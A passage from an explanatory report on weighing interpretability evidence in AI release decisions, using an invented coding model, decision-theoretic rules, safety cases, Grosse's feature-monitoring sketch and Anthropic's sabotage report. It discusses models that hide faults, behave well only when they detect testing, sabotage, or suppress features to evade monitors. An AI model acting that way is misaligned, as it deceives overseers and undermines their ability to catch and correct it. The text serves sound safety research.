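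Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Agents sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate its signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Developers should therefore validate a tool while its intended user is using it, since a tool that does well in a separate test may add nothing to an audit.

AuditBench provides only half of what a developer needs for the calculation about clean results. All its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent has ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. A developer would need to include unaltered models and count the false positives. The 56 models also contain only 14 distinct behaviours, so even a perfect score would support a detection rate of only about 81% for new kinds of behaviour.

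### Whether interpretability can reliably find deception

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejected a popular argument for interpretability that he used to accept, which is that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal workings. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thinks that interpretability has problems just as serious. Its tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and progress is hard to measure without a ground truth. Models may also contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules that nobody will fully describe. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools.

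Nanda's most important objection for a release decision is that failing to find a deception circuit could just mean the researchers missed it, although finding one would be informative. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out such a circuit. Nanda concludes that no current approach, internal or behavioural, is likely to make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, but says that new research methods or automated researchers could change this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a simple technique that works and recommended a portfolio of different methods. Even a weak method adds something to a portfolio if its errors differ from those of the others.

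One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. The usual answer is that this is a long way off. One sceptic estimated that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. Nanda adds that a feature's label may not be quite accurate, so harmful behaviour could remain in the part that researchers think they understand.

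Another reply is that developers don't need to find every instance of deception if they only need to know whether it is rising or falling from one model to the next. But this comparison works only if the detection rate stays the same. A fall in detected deception could also mean that newer models hide it better, and the AuditBench results suggest that detection rates can change a lot with training.

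Some critics think Nanda is too generous to behavioural methods. Companies train their models' outputs heavily to sound friendly and honest but put less direct pressure on the internals, so a released model's internals may be more informative than its answers. Experiments on model organisms would understate this advantage, because researchers train the organisms' outputs less heavily. This is plausible, but none of the auditing games tests it directly. Others are more pessimistic than Nanda and doubt that internal evidence alone would convince anyone outside the research team that a model is deceptive.

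Nanda's main claim holds up well on current evidence. The best tool in AuditBench missed 42% of planted behaviours, and planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. But the claim is about high reliability, and a tool that falls far short of that can still be worth using.

Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the new aim as making progress on safety problems in current models and measuring that progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with checkable answers that stand in for the real problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this favours whatever scores better than behavioural methods, at the expense of understanding. It singles out natural language autoencoders for criticism because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description,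 and the description may be invented.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a more practical objection, using deception probes as its example. A developer can train a probe without understanding how the model works, but then has to do much more work to establish when the probe can be trusted. As part of that work, the developer of the coding model would need dozens of confirmed cases of concealment, but has only four.

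## Choosing an action when several explanations remain

For the invented coding model, the steering test raised the probability of role-play from 0.50 to 0.89, and lowered the probability of evaluation awareness from 0.30 to 0.09 and of concealment from 0.20 to 0.02. Whether to release the model depends on both these probabilities and how much damage each mistake would do.

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) represents that damage as a loss, a number that depends on what is true and what the decision-maker does. The coding model's developer assigns a loss to each combination of action and label. These losses are also invented.

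| Action | Role-play | Evaluation awareness | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Withhold | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The unit could be a million dollars, or anything else the developer cares about. Withholding causes the same loss under every label, because users go without the product whatever the feature means. Restricted release loses some users but limits the harm. Each action is best under exactly one label, so we can't rule any of them out from the table alone.

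### Worst case, regret and expected loss

The worst-case rule compares the largest loss in each row and picks the action for which that loss is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_y \ell(a,y),$$

where $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss from action $a$ if label $y$ is right. The largest losses are 100, 30 and 25, so a developer who follows this rule withholds the model. The rule goes back to *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945). Wald recommended it cautiously. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote a passage from 1950 in which Wald considers it reasonable when no prior probabilities exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

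The main objection is that a single entry can determine the choice, however improbable it is. Compared with restricted release, withholding saves 5 units if the feature is about concealment and costs 17 more if it is about role-play. Withholding has the lowest expected loss only if concealment has a probability of at least 72%. A far-fetched entry can also shift the choice away from withholding. Suppose someone adds a fourth label, under which the feature helps the model remove malicious code, so that withholding would cost 40 and the other actions nothing. The largest losses become 30 for restricted release, 40 for withholding and 100 for the third action, so the developer switches to restricted release, even if nobody believes the new label.

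One reply is to apply the rule only to explanations that the evidence has not ruled out, which is what an explanation set is for. Another comes from Puppe and Schlag (2006), who show that the usual axioms behind the rule allow a decision-maker to ignore a bad state of the world if its outcomes are always worse than those in every other state. That makes sense for a disaster that no action can soften. But withholding the model reduces the loss from concealment from 100 to 25, so the developer should not ignore concealment on these grounds.

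The regret rule measures each loss against the best the developer could have done under the same label:

$$\min_a \max_y \big[\ell(a,y) - \min_{a'} \ell(a',y)\big].$$

| Action | Role-play | Evaluation awareness | Concealment | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 8 | 75 | 75 |
| Restricted release | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Withhold | 25 | 13 | 0 | 25 |

The developer now chooses restricted release. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in the 1950s and thought it suited groups whose members disagree about the probabilities, since no member has to accept another's estimates. Members of a company's board often disagree in this way.

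The usual objection is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also rebuild the model from scratch, with losses of 60, 60 and 0. The last figure is 0 because the developer would have to rebuild a model that conceals things anyway. The greatest regret from restricted release rises to 30, because the best possible loss under concealment is now 0. The greatest regret from withholding stays at 25, so the developer now withholds the model, even though rebuilding has a greatest regret of 60 and would not be chosen. A defender can reply that regret measures how far an action falls short of the best one available, and restricted release does fall further short if a better response to concealment exists. But this gives whoever draws up the list of actions considerable influence over the choice, so the developer should fix the list before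 seeing the result.

The third rule uses the probabilities. It multiplies each loss by the probability of its label and picks the action with the lowest total.

| Action | Expected loss before the steering test | Expected loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 26.0 | 3.8 |
| Restricted release | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Withhold | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The steering test therefore moves the developer from restricted to full release. With $e$ for the probability of evaluation awareness and $c$ for that of concealment, restricted release is better than full release whenever

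$$16e + 78c > 8.$$

If evaluation awareness stays at 0.09, the break-even probability of concealment is about 8.4%. The estimated probability is 2%, well below that, but it could be as high as 18% because only four concealment features are known. At 18%, full release would have an expected loss of 19.1, compared with 12.2 for restricted release.

This illustrates the standard objection that expected loss treats a poorly supported probability exactly like a well-supported one. But the calculation also shows how accurate the probability needs to be for the decision. Full release remains the better choice as long as the probability of the steering result under concealment is below about 0.23. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test only 12 concealment features and find that none gives that result.

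### When one set of probabilities is not enough

A developer who distrusts the steering test could keep using both sets of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler give a rule for doing this and motivate it with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People are typically indifferent between red and black within each urn, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than black from B must think black is less than 50% likely in B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

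Their explanation is that people consider several probabilities possible for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. In terms of losses, the rule is

$$\min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(a,Y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker admits. For the coding model, the worst expected losses are 26 for full release, 13.6 for restricted release and 25 for withholding. The developer chooses restricted release. With only one distribution in the set, the rule is the same as minimising expected loss, and with every possible distribution in it, the same as the worst-case rule.

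Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they followed this rule with some set of distributions. The most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one, because mixing can hedge. But the theorem derives the set from the person's preferences, so it doesn't help a developer decide which distributions to include. That choice matters because the rule scores each action under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

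If a developer allows every possible probability distribution over the explanations, to be safe, evidence becomes useless. If the probability of concealment can be anything from 0 to 1 before a test, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses this problem as "belief inertia". Excluding the extremes helps. If role-play and concealment are the only explanations, and the probability of concealment is between 1% and 99%, a result 18 times as likely under role-play as under concealment would narrow that range to between 0.06% and 85%. The upper end is still too high for a comfortable release, which seems right given how uncertain the developer was before the test.

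Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example of another weakness. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%, and one of the available options pays 2.35 whichever way it lands. The rule selects that option, although for every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected payoff. Choosing at random between two of the other options, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, would also be better, since it pays 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails. This weakness matters little in the coding example, because restricted release is the best action under one of the two admitted distributions, and a board would find it hard to defend choosing at random whether to release a model.

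The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a less pessimistic rule, which keeps every action that is best under at least one admitted distribution. Here it keeps full and restricted release and eliminates withholding. Peter Walley's rule eliminates an action only if a single other action is better under every admitted distribution. It gives the same result here, but it can keep more options than Levi's, as in the coin example, where it also keeps the option that pays 2.35.

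Both rules may fail to produce a decision. Levi thought this could be the honest outcome. In a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argues that refusing to name a probability can come from a clear judgement that any number would be arbitrary. But the board still has to act on the release date, and the approach in *Objective and Subjective Rationality* is probably the most useful one for it. This approach treats a preference as objective if one action is better than another under every admitted distribution, and compares worst expected losses to decide the rest. A safety report could then say that withholding is worse than restricted release under every admitted distribution, and that choosing restricted over full release is a matter of caution. A board member who wanted full release would know which judgement to dispute.

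All of these rules can lead to bad choices when someone applies them to one decision at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by Adam Elga with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. A person who judged each bet separately by its worst expected payoff would refuse both, although together they guarantee a profit of 5. A developer should therefore compare whole plans, because if it decides separately on a release and on the monitoring that would make it safe, it could reject both even if the combination is worth having.

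### What another test is worth

The loss table also sets an upper limit on the value of further testing. If the developer knew the right label, it would choose full release for role-play, restricted release for evaluation awareness and withholding for concealment, with losses of 0, 12 and 25. Weighted by the probabilities after the steering test, these losses average $0.09 \times 12 + 0.02 \times 25 = 1.58$. The lowest expected loss without further information is 3.8, so perfect information is worth about 2.2 units. A test is not worth running if the money and delay it requires amount to a larger loss than this.

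Before the steering test, the developer had a 50.5% chance of getting the result it got, which led to full release. Any other result would have led to restricted release. The average loss over both possibilities was 11.1 units with the test and 13.6 without it, so the test was worth about 2.5 units. Perfect information would have been worth 5.0.

An imperfect test can be worth much less than the upper limit. For example, a follow-up test might detect 60% of cases of concealment and raise a false alarm in 10% of other cases. An alarm would raise the probability of concealment from 2% to about 11%, just enough to justify restricted release. The test is worth only 0.2 units, because an alarm is fairly unlikely and switching to restricted release after one would gain little. A test is worth nothing for this decision if every result would lead to the same action, though it may help with later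 decisions.

Under the worst-case rule, even perfect information has no value here. A developer who follows the rule withholds the model and loses 25. Perfect information might reveal concealment, and the developer would then still withhold the model and lose 25, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Under the regret rule, perfect information reduces the greatest regret from 8 to 0. This difference seems a serious reason not to use the worst-case rule alone when more tests are possible.

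I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, on average, free information never harms someone who minimises expected loss. This result can fail for someone who uses several probability distributions instead of one. For example, a probe might detect concealment perfectly, except that its output may be reversed, and the developer has no idea how likely that is. After either reading, the probability of concealment could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the reading, the developer would have released the model in full, at an expected loss of 3.8. Afterwards, whatever the reading, the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler leads it to withhold the model, at a loss of 25. Philosophers call this widening of the probability range dilation, and they disagree about whether it is a defect of the theory. To avoid it, the developer should try the probe on a few known cases before looking at the disputed feature.

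### From an explanation set to an action

A developer that has an explanation set but no probabilities it trusts can apply the worst-case rule within the set. The 95% set for the coding model contains all three labels, so the developer withholds the model. The 90% set leaves out concealment, so the developer chooses restricted release, whose largest loss is now 12, compared with 20 and 25 for the other two actions. Changing only the coverage level changes the decision, which is another reason to choose the level before running the tool.

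Combining a set with the worst-case rule may look like an arbitrary piece of pessimism, but Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that it is the right method for a certain kind of decision-maker. This person wants to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the loss stays below some limit, and wants the limit to be as low as possible. In symbols, they choose an action $a(x)$ and a limit $t(x)$ for each case $x$ so that

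$$P\big(\ell(a(X),Y) \le t(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and make the average limit as small as they can. Financial analysts call such a limit the value at risk.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof of the easier half of the result. The chosen action is the one whose worst loss within the set is smallest, and $t$ is that worst loss. Whenever the set contains the right label, the loss is at most $t$. The set contains the right label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the loss is at most $t$ with at least that probability.

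Kiyani and colleagues also show that if the developer knows only the sets and their coverage, no other way of choosing actions offers a better guarantee against the least favourable data consistent with that coverage. They further show that a developer who knew all the probabilities would lose nothing by reducing them to a set, provided it designed the set with the losses in mind. The best set for a chosen action contains the labels under which that action's loss stays within the limit.

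With the probabilities from after the steering test, the results for the coding model are as follows.

| Required probability | Lowest limit on the loss | Action | Labels in the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25 | Withhold | All three |
| 95% | 12 | Restricted release | Role-play, evaluation awareness |
| 85% | 0 | Full release | Role-play |

The theory assumes that the developer knows the losses and that $\alpha$ is below 0.5. To build the sets from data, Kiyani and colleagues also assume exchangeability, which is doubtful for this feature, and their guarantee is again an average over many cases. The losses must also depend only on the action and on a label that the action does not affect. The feature's meaning is such a label, since releasing the model doesn't change it. But the action may change how the model behaves. A model that recognises tests could mistake a closely monitored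 release for another test and behave well throughout. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that depend on the action by building a separate set for each action.

The most important assumption for safety is that the decision-maker does not care how large the losses are in the remaining cases. If the loss from releasing a model that conceals things were a million instead of 100, the last two rows of the table would not change. The design of the best set makes this worse, because it leaves out the labels that the chosen action handles badly. A board that saw only the 85% set would read "role-play" and approve a full release. It could not tell that the set omitted concealment partly because a full release would go so badly in that case.

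Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by minimising expected loss instead. They suppose that the right label lies in the set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and that nothing else is known, and calculate the largest expected loss that each action could have:

$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\max\big\{\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a),\ 0\big\}.$$

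Here $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. For the 85% set, which contains only role-play, full release has a value of $0 + 0.15 \times 100 = 15$, restricted release has a value of $8 + 0.15 \times 22 = 11.3$, and withholding stays at 25. The developer therefore chooses restricted release. In experiments on tasks such as medical diagnosis, Wang and Dobriban's method led to fewer critical mistakes than the pure worst-case rule, especially when errors outside the set caused large losses.

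The derivation assumes that the coverage holds for each individual case, but the experiments used coverage that holds only on average across cases. The formula also requires a loss for every explanation outside the set, and the developer has no figures for explanations it never thought of. The best it can do is add a "something else" column to its loss table and fill it with pessimistic figures, perhaps those for concealment.

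The formula also doesn't prevent the jump between the 90% and the 95% set. For the 90% set, restricted release is the best action, with a value of 13.8. The 95% set includes concealment, and the formula allows it any probability up to 1. This raises the value for restricted release to 30, so the developer withholds the model. A set can't show that a label is possible but unlikely, so if the developer has even rough probabilities, it should use them alongside the set.

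*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) describes a way to do so by averaging the loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Using the probabilities from after the steering test, the worst 15% of outcomes from a full release are 2% at a loss of 100, 9% at 20 and 4% at 0, which average 25.3. The average for restricted release is 13.3, so the developer again chooses restricted release, although value at risk led to full release at the same level. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) combines this averaging with a set of distributions. At one extreme of its settings, the method becomes the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. At the other, it approaches Wald's rule, applied to every outcome that is possible under at least one admitted distribution. A developer can therefore pick a level of caution between the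 two.

### Thresholds, stages and defaults

The developer can settle most of the decision before release day by writing down the actions, the losses, the coverage level and the probabilities at which it would change course, so that the board doesn't have to argue about decision theory that day. With evaluation awareness at 9%, the losses in the table lead to full release if concealment is below 8.4%, to restricted release up to about 76%, and to withholding above that.

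The main reason to fix these numbers early is that a developer who already knows the result can find reasons to adjust them. A 9% probability of concealment rules out a full release if the loss from concealment is 100, but not if someone argues that the loss is 90. Developers can check how far an estimate would have to move to change the decision. At a probability of 2%, restricted release is better only if the loss from fully releasing a model that conceals things exceeds 350, so the developer could be wrong about the loss by a factor of three and still make the right choice. Near the threshold, small errors can change the decision, so comparing the threshold with an upper limit on the probability is safer than using the best estimate. For the coding model that upper limit is 18%, which points to restricted release.

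A new attack or a change in who uses the model can make the loss estimates behind a fixed threshold wrong, so the developer needs some way to revise those estimates. It could require a written reason for each revision and a signature from someone who gains nothing from the release.

Developers can also release a model in stages and reconsider after each one. Suppose the first tenth of the release period reveals which label is right, and the developer then takes the best action for the remaining nine tenths. The table gives the expected losses, using the probabilities after the steering test. In the first column, all losses build up evenly and stop when the developer changes course. In the second, a model that conceals things does all its harm in the first stage.

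| First stage | Harm stops on withdrawal | Harm happens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Restricted release | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Full release without review has an expected loss of 3.8. If the harm is reversible, the developer should begin with a full release, because it is probably safe and the developer can correct a mistake with little loss. If the harm is immediate, withdrawing the model would prevent little of it, so starting with a restricted release is better even though the probabilities are the same. For a coding model, faulty edits may already be in other companies' products by the time anyone notices. Developers who publish a model's weights can't withdraw the copies at all. A promise to withdraw a model, such as the rollback rule in Anthropic's sketch of a safety case, therefore deserves credit only for the harm that withdrawal would stop.

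The calculation also assumes that the first stage is informative. This is least likely if the correct explanation is evaluation awareness, since the model may behave well for as long as it detects unusual monitoring. A first stage without problems is then weak evidence that the model is safe. The developer should therefore decide in advance what evidence it needs to proceed, such as a minimum number of reviewed sessions from ordinary users, and not move to the next stage just because time has passed.

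Even with thresholds and stages, some results will remain inconclusive, and somebody has to decide what happens then. Otherwise the software or the schedule will determine it. When Gao's monitor had too few calibration cases, for example, it in effect let everything through by default.

Simeone distinguishes two kinds of default. One is a "safe" action, which gives up the best possible outcome in exchange for a predictable one. Withholding the coding model is a safe action in this sense, since its loss is 25 under every label. The other is abstention, in which the decision-maker passes the case to someone else. Simeone notes that one can either assign abstention its own loss or judge it by the action that eventually follows. The second approach is more informative for AI releases because it shows that a developer is releasing by default if it refers every unclear result to a board that approves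 nearly all of them.

The developer has to define "inconclusive" before applying a default. Evidence could reasonably count as inconclusive if the explanation set contains labels that call for different actions, if two defensible analyses would often lead to different actions, or if there are too few known cases to calibrate the label that matters most. The coding feature meets all three criteria. Restricted release seems the best default for it, because the result would be at most 8 units worse than that of the best action. This depends on how well the restrictions work. If a restricted release could cause a loss of 300 under concealment, that gap could reach 275, and withholding would be the better default.

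The default also affects how hard the developer tries to get a clear answer. A developer has a reason to gather better evidence if unclear results lead to restrictions, but if they lead to full release, it gains nothing by resolving them and may even benefit from a weak test. This supports Buhl and colleagues' proposed rule that a system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. However, more testing will not resolve some ambiguities, so a default without an end date could keep a useful product restricted permanently. A review date avoids this, as long as the board must make a new decision on that date rather than let the restrictions expire automatically.

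### Who bears the cost of each error

A single loss table adds together losses that fall on different people. If the developer releases a model that conceals things, much of the harm falls on users and on people who rely on those users' software but never chose the model. If the developer withholds a harmless model, it loses revenue and users lose a useful tool. Under a restricted release, the losses probably fall on smaller customers outside the selected group.

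How losses are split between the developer and other people can change the decision. In the invented example, suppose that restricted release causes 8 units of lost use, withholding causes 25, and all other losses are harm to other people. Suppose also that the developer bears all of the lost use but only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The developer's own losses are then as follows.

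| Action | Role-play | Evaluation awareness | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Restricted release | 8 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Withhold | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Using the probabilities from before the steering test, the developer's expected loss would be 5.2 under full release and 9.1 under restricted release, so it would prefer full release. For everyone together, restricted release is much better, with an expected loss of 13.6 compared with 26 for full release. The developer would have to bear about 39% of the harm before it preferred restricted release. Both calculations use the same decision rule and probabilities, so better interpretability evidence would not remove this kind of disagreement.

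A regulator may have the opposite bias. If the public blames it for every accident but never for delaying a useful product, it counts almost no loss from withholding a model and will tend to withhold too much. The two mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. The developer sees lost revenue almost immediately, while concealed faults may take years to surface and may be hard to trace to the model. But a developer that withholds a harmless model may never find out that it was harmless, so nobody learns from the mistake.

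A reviewer should ask for separate estimates of the losses to the developer, its users and everyone else, and ask who supplied each one. The developer is well placed to estimate its own lost revenue, but it shouldn't be the only one to estimate the harm to people outside the company, because a lower figure makes its preferred action look safer.

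## Using interpretability evidence in a safety case

Once the developer of the hypothetical coding model has chosen an action, it has to set out its reasons so that others can check them. In a safety case, it splits the claim that a release is safe into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a Ministry of Defence standard that requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. How much an unclear interpretability result weakens the argument depends on where in the argument the developer uses it.

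### Load-bearing, supporting and exploratory evidence

Suppose the developer wants a full release and drafts this argument, which is invented like the rest of the example:

- In a year of full release, faults that the model hides from users will not cause serious harm.
  - The model does not hide faults from users.
    - The feature that activates while it edits code represents role-play. The evidence is the steering test.
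    - The model's summaries matched its edits in every behavioural test.
  - Code review would catch hidden faults in time. The evidence is a trial in which reviewers found 90% of planted faults.

Evidence is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it. If the developer had no behavioural tests and no code review, the conclusion would depend entirely on the role-play label, and any doubt about the label would carry over to the conclusion. The developer puts the probability of concealment at 2%, but it could be as high as 18%. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a mass-casualty event per year. If a model that conceals faults were certain to cause such an event, other safeguards would have to reduce the 2% risk by a factor of 200,000 to reach that target. Interpretability evidence of this quality can't show alone that the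 target is met.

Adding supports reduces the doubt, but how much depends on whether they fail together. If reviewers miss 10% of hidden faults, the chance that the model hides faults and reviewers miss a given one is 0.2%, or 1.8% on the pessimistic estimate. This assumes that reviewers catch deliberately hidden faults as often as they caught planted ones. If they caught only half of the deliberately hidden faults, the figures would be 1% and 9%.

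The behavioural tests are less independent of the feature than they look. The developer gives a 9% probability that the feature represents evaluation awareness. That label doesn't contradict any line of the argument, but if it is right, the model may have written accurate summaries only because it recognised the tests. Deleting the line about the feature wouldn't solve this, because the reason to distrust the tests would remain.

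A more modest use of the feature is to find sessions worth reading. Reviewers could take 500 sessions where it was strongly active and compare each summary with the edit. The safety case would then cite what they found in the edits, and nobody would need to know what the feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool this way when its descriptions led them to look for faulty training data. But if the developer adds that it searched and found nothing else, the safety case also depends on the tool's detection rate.

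| Use of the feature | What the argument needs | Effect of leaving all three labels open |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing proof | Role-play is the right label | The conclusion doesn't follow |
| One support among several | The other supports hold under every label | The conclusion is weaker, especially if the tests are also in doubt |
| Finding problems | Reviewers can judge the sessions without the label | None, unless the developer claims the search was complete |

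If a safety case uses interpretability only to find problems, the developer must address any alarming result but gets little credit for a clean one. A developer that cares only about getting its case approved would therefore do better not to look. A reviewer can correct this incentive by treating the lack of a search for problems as a gap in the case.

### A safety case built on features

The best-known attempt to make interpretability load-bearing is one of the arguments in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse of Anthropic wrote in November 2024. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. Anthropic presented the arguments as hypothetical. This one aims to show that a model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without setting off a monitor on its features.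 It has these parts:

1. The developer breaks the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder or a similar method.
2. It picks out features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, which should almost never be active in legitimate use. It also picks out features of medium concern, which are worrying only in some contexts. Deception, for example, is harmless in a game.
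3. It ablates these features in model organisms and checks that the dangerous behaviour stops.
4. It steers features to see whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.
5. In red-team games, one group builds a model organism meant to misbehave in a specific context without being caught, and another group tries to catch it with the developer's tools.
6. After release, the developer monitors the features and analyses flagged sessions in detail. If features of high concern are active more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

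The developer must also avoid training the model against these features, because this could teach it to suppress them without changing its behavior. Grosse himself thought the argument did not fully rule out sabotage.

The rollback rule is useful because the developer commits to an action before seeing any results. But someone first has to decide which features are of high concern, which is difficult when a label is ambiguous. The coding model's feature is active whenever the model edits code, so if the developer classed it as high concern, the rule would end the release on the first day. The rule would never apply to the feature if it were classed as role-play.

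The rule also needs features with extremely few false activations. If the coding model handles a million sessions a day, a feature that is wrongly active in one session in 100,000 would be wrongly active about ten times a day. To limit false activations to five a year, the rate would have to be about one in 73 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 219 million harmless sessions without an activation, probably more than a developer can run before release. The developer could count only activations that reviewers confirm as harmful, but then the rule would depend on how reviewers interpret an unclear signal.

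### Objections to the sketch

A reader of Grosse's sketch asked how anyone would find features of high concern. Dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, generally learns only features that are active on some of the inputs it sees, so a feature that is almost never active in normal use won't be among them. The developer could look for it in an earlier version of the model that had less safety training, or in activations recorded while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't produce. The developer could also prompt or perturb the model to misbehave. Prompting is unlikely to be enough, since the model is meant to refuse catastrophic actions even when told to take them. All of these methods rely on the feature working the same way when the model misbehaves on its own.

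Features of medium concern are easier to find because they have harmless uses. A model that plays a dishonest car salesman has to lie, and a deception feature learned from such conversations might also activate when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. The developer would still need to test whether it does.

Defenders of the sketch replied that finding such features is an open problem, and that single features may not be needed. The monitor could use circuits or a combination of features, such as an active feature for harmful intent together with an inactive feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character. A combination would suit the coding model if it had separate features for concealment and role-play, but in that model both are possible labels for the same feature. Another suggestion was to replace the features with a classifier trained to recognise catastrophic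 behaviour. This avoids the search for rare features, but the developer then needs examples of the behaviour for training and calibration.

Another objection is that ablation provides weaker evidence than the sketch requires. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from sabotaging something, the feature mattered for that behaviour in that model. The sketch depends on the much stronger claim that no sabotage can happen without the feature. Some other combination of features might produce sabotage, or something that doesn't resemble a feature at all. The GPT-2 connections that Chen and colleagues found show a related problem, that a model can have several ways to produce the same result. More capable models would presumably have more ways, so the evidence would get weaker as the danger increased.

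One commenter defended a weaker version. The commenter would be more than 80% confident that a feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt in use if it had proved necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it without much tuning on those cases. Combined with a shutdown, that would cut the risk more than fivefold. But the commenter doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and worried about false alarms. This seems a fair assessment of the sketch. A fivefold reduction is valuable, but it supports a claim that the developer would probably catch the model, which is weaker than the sketch's claim that the model will be unable to succeed unnoticed.

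Critics also pointed out that the sketch has only three model organisms. One critic estimated that even if the monitor worked on all three, it would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is consistent with the earlier result that three successes in a row are only enough to establish a detection rate of at least 37%.

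The argument depends partly on claims that aren't about interpretability. People who analyse a flagged session must recognise serious misbehaviour and stop it before it does harm. The argument also assumes that the model can't manipulate its own activations unless training rewards it for that, and Grosse said a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One reader proposed a simple test: ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. If larger models do this better, the assumption is becoming less plausible.

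### Arguments from what a model believes

A 2024 classification of safety arguments includes one based on eliciting latent knowledge, which means reading a model's beliefs from its internals. The argument is that a model about to cause harm deliberately would know it was doing so. If a tool can detect that knowledge regardless of what the model writes, and finds none, then the model is not about to cause harm deliberately.

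This would answer the question about the coding model more directly than a feature label would. The model should believe that its edit contains something the user doesn't know about if the feature is about concealment, but not if it is about role-play.

The tool is hard to check because developers can train it only on questions whose answers people know. On those questions, a tool that reports the model's beliefs gives the same answers as one that reports what a well-informed person would believe. Their answers differ when the model has information that people lack, such as a fault that every reviewer missed, which is when the developer needs the tool. More training data of the same kind can't distinguish the two tools. Researchers can partly address this by having people with limited information label the training data, then testing the tool on cases where the researchers know those labels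 are wrong.

Even a perfect reader of the model's beliefs would miss some faults. The model might have no belief about whether the code is fine, just as it might have none about the invented city names that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used. It might also introduce a serious fault by accident and believe that the code is fine. The argument therefore covers only deliberate harm, and a safety case would need ordinary testing for the rest.

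### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, is much closer to a real safety case. It covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a preset limit.

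The main model studied was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and supported this with three general claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when told to, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The company then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as inserting weaknesses into code or poisoning the training data of later models, and graded each safeguard as weak, moderate or strong.

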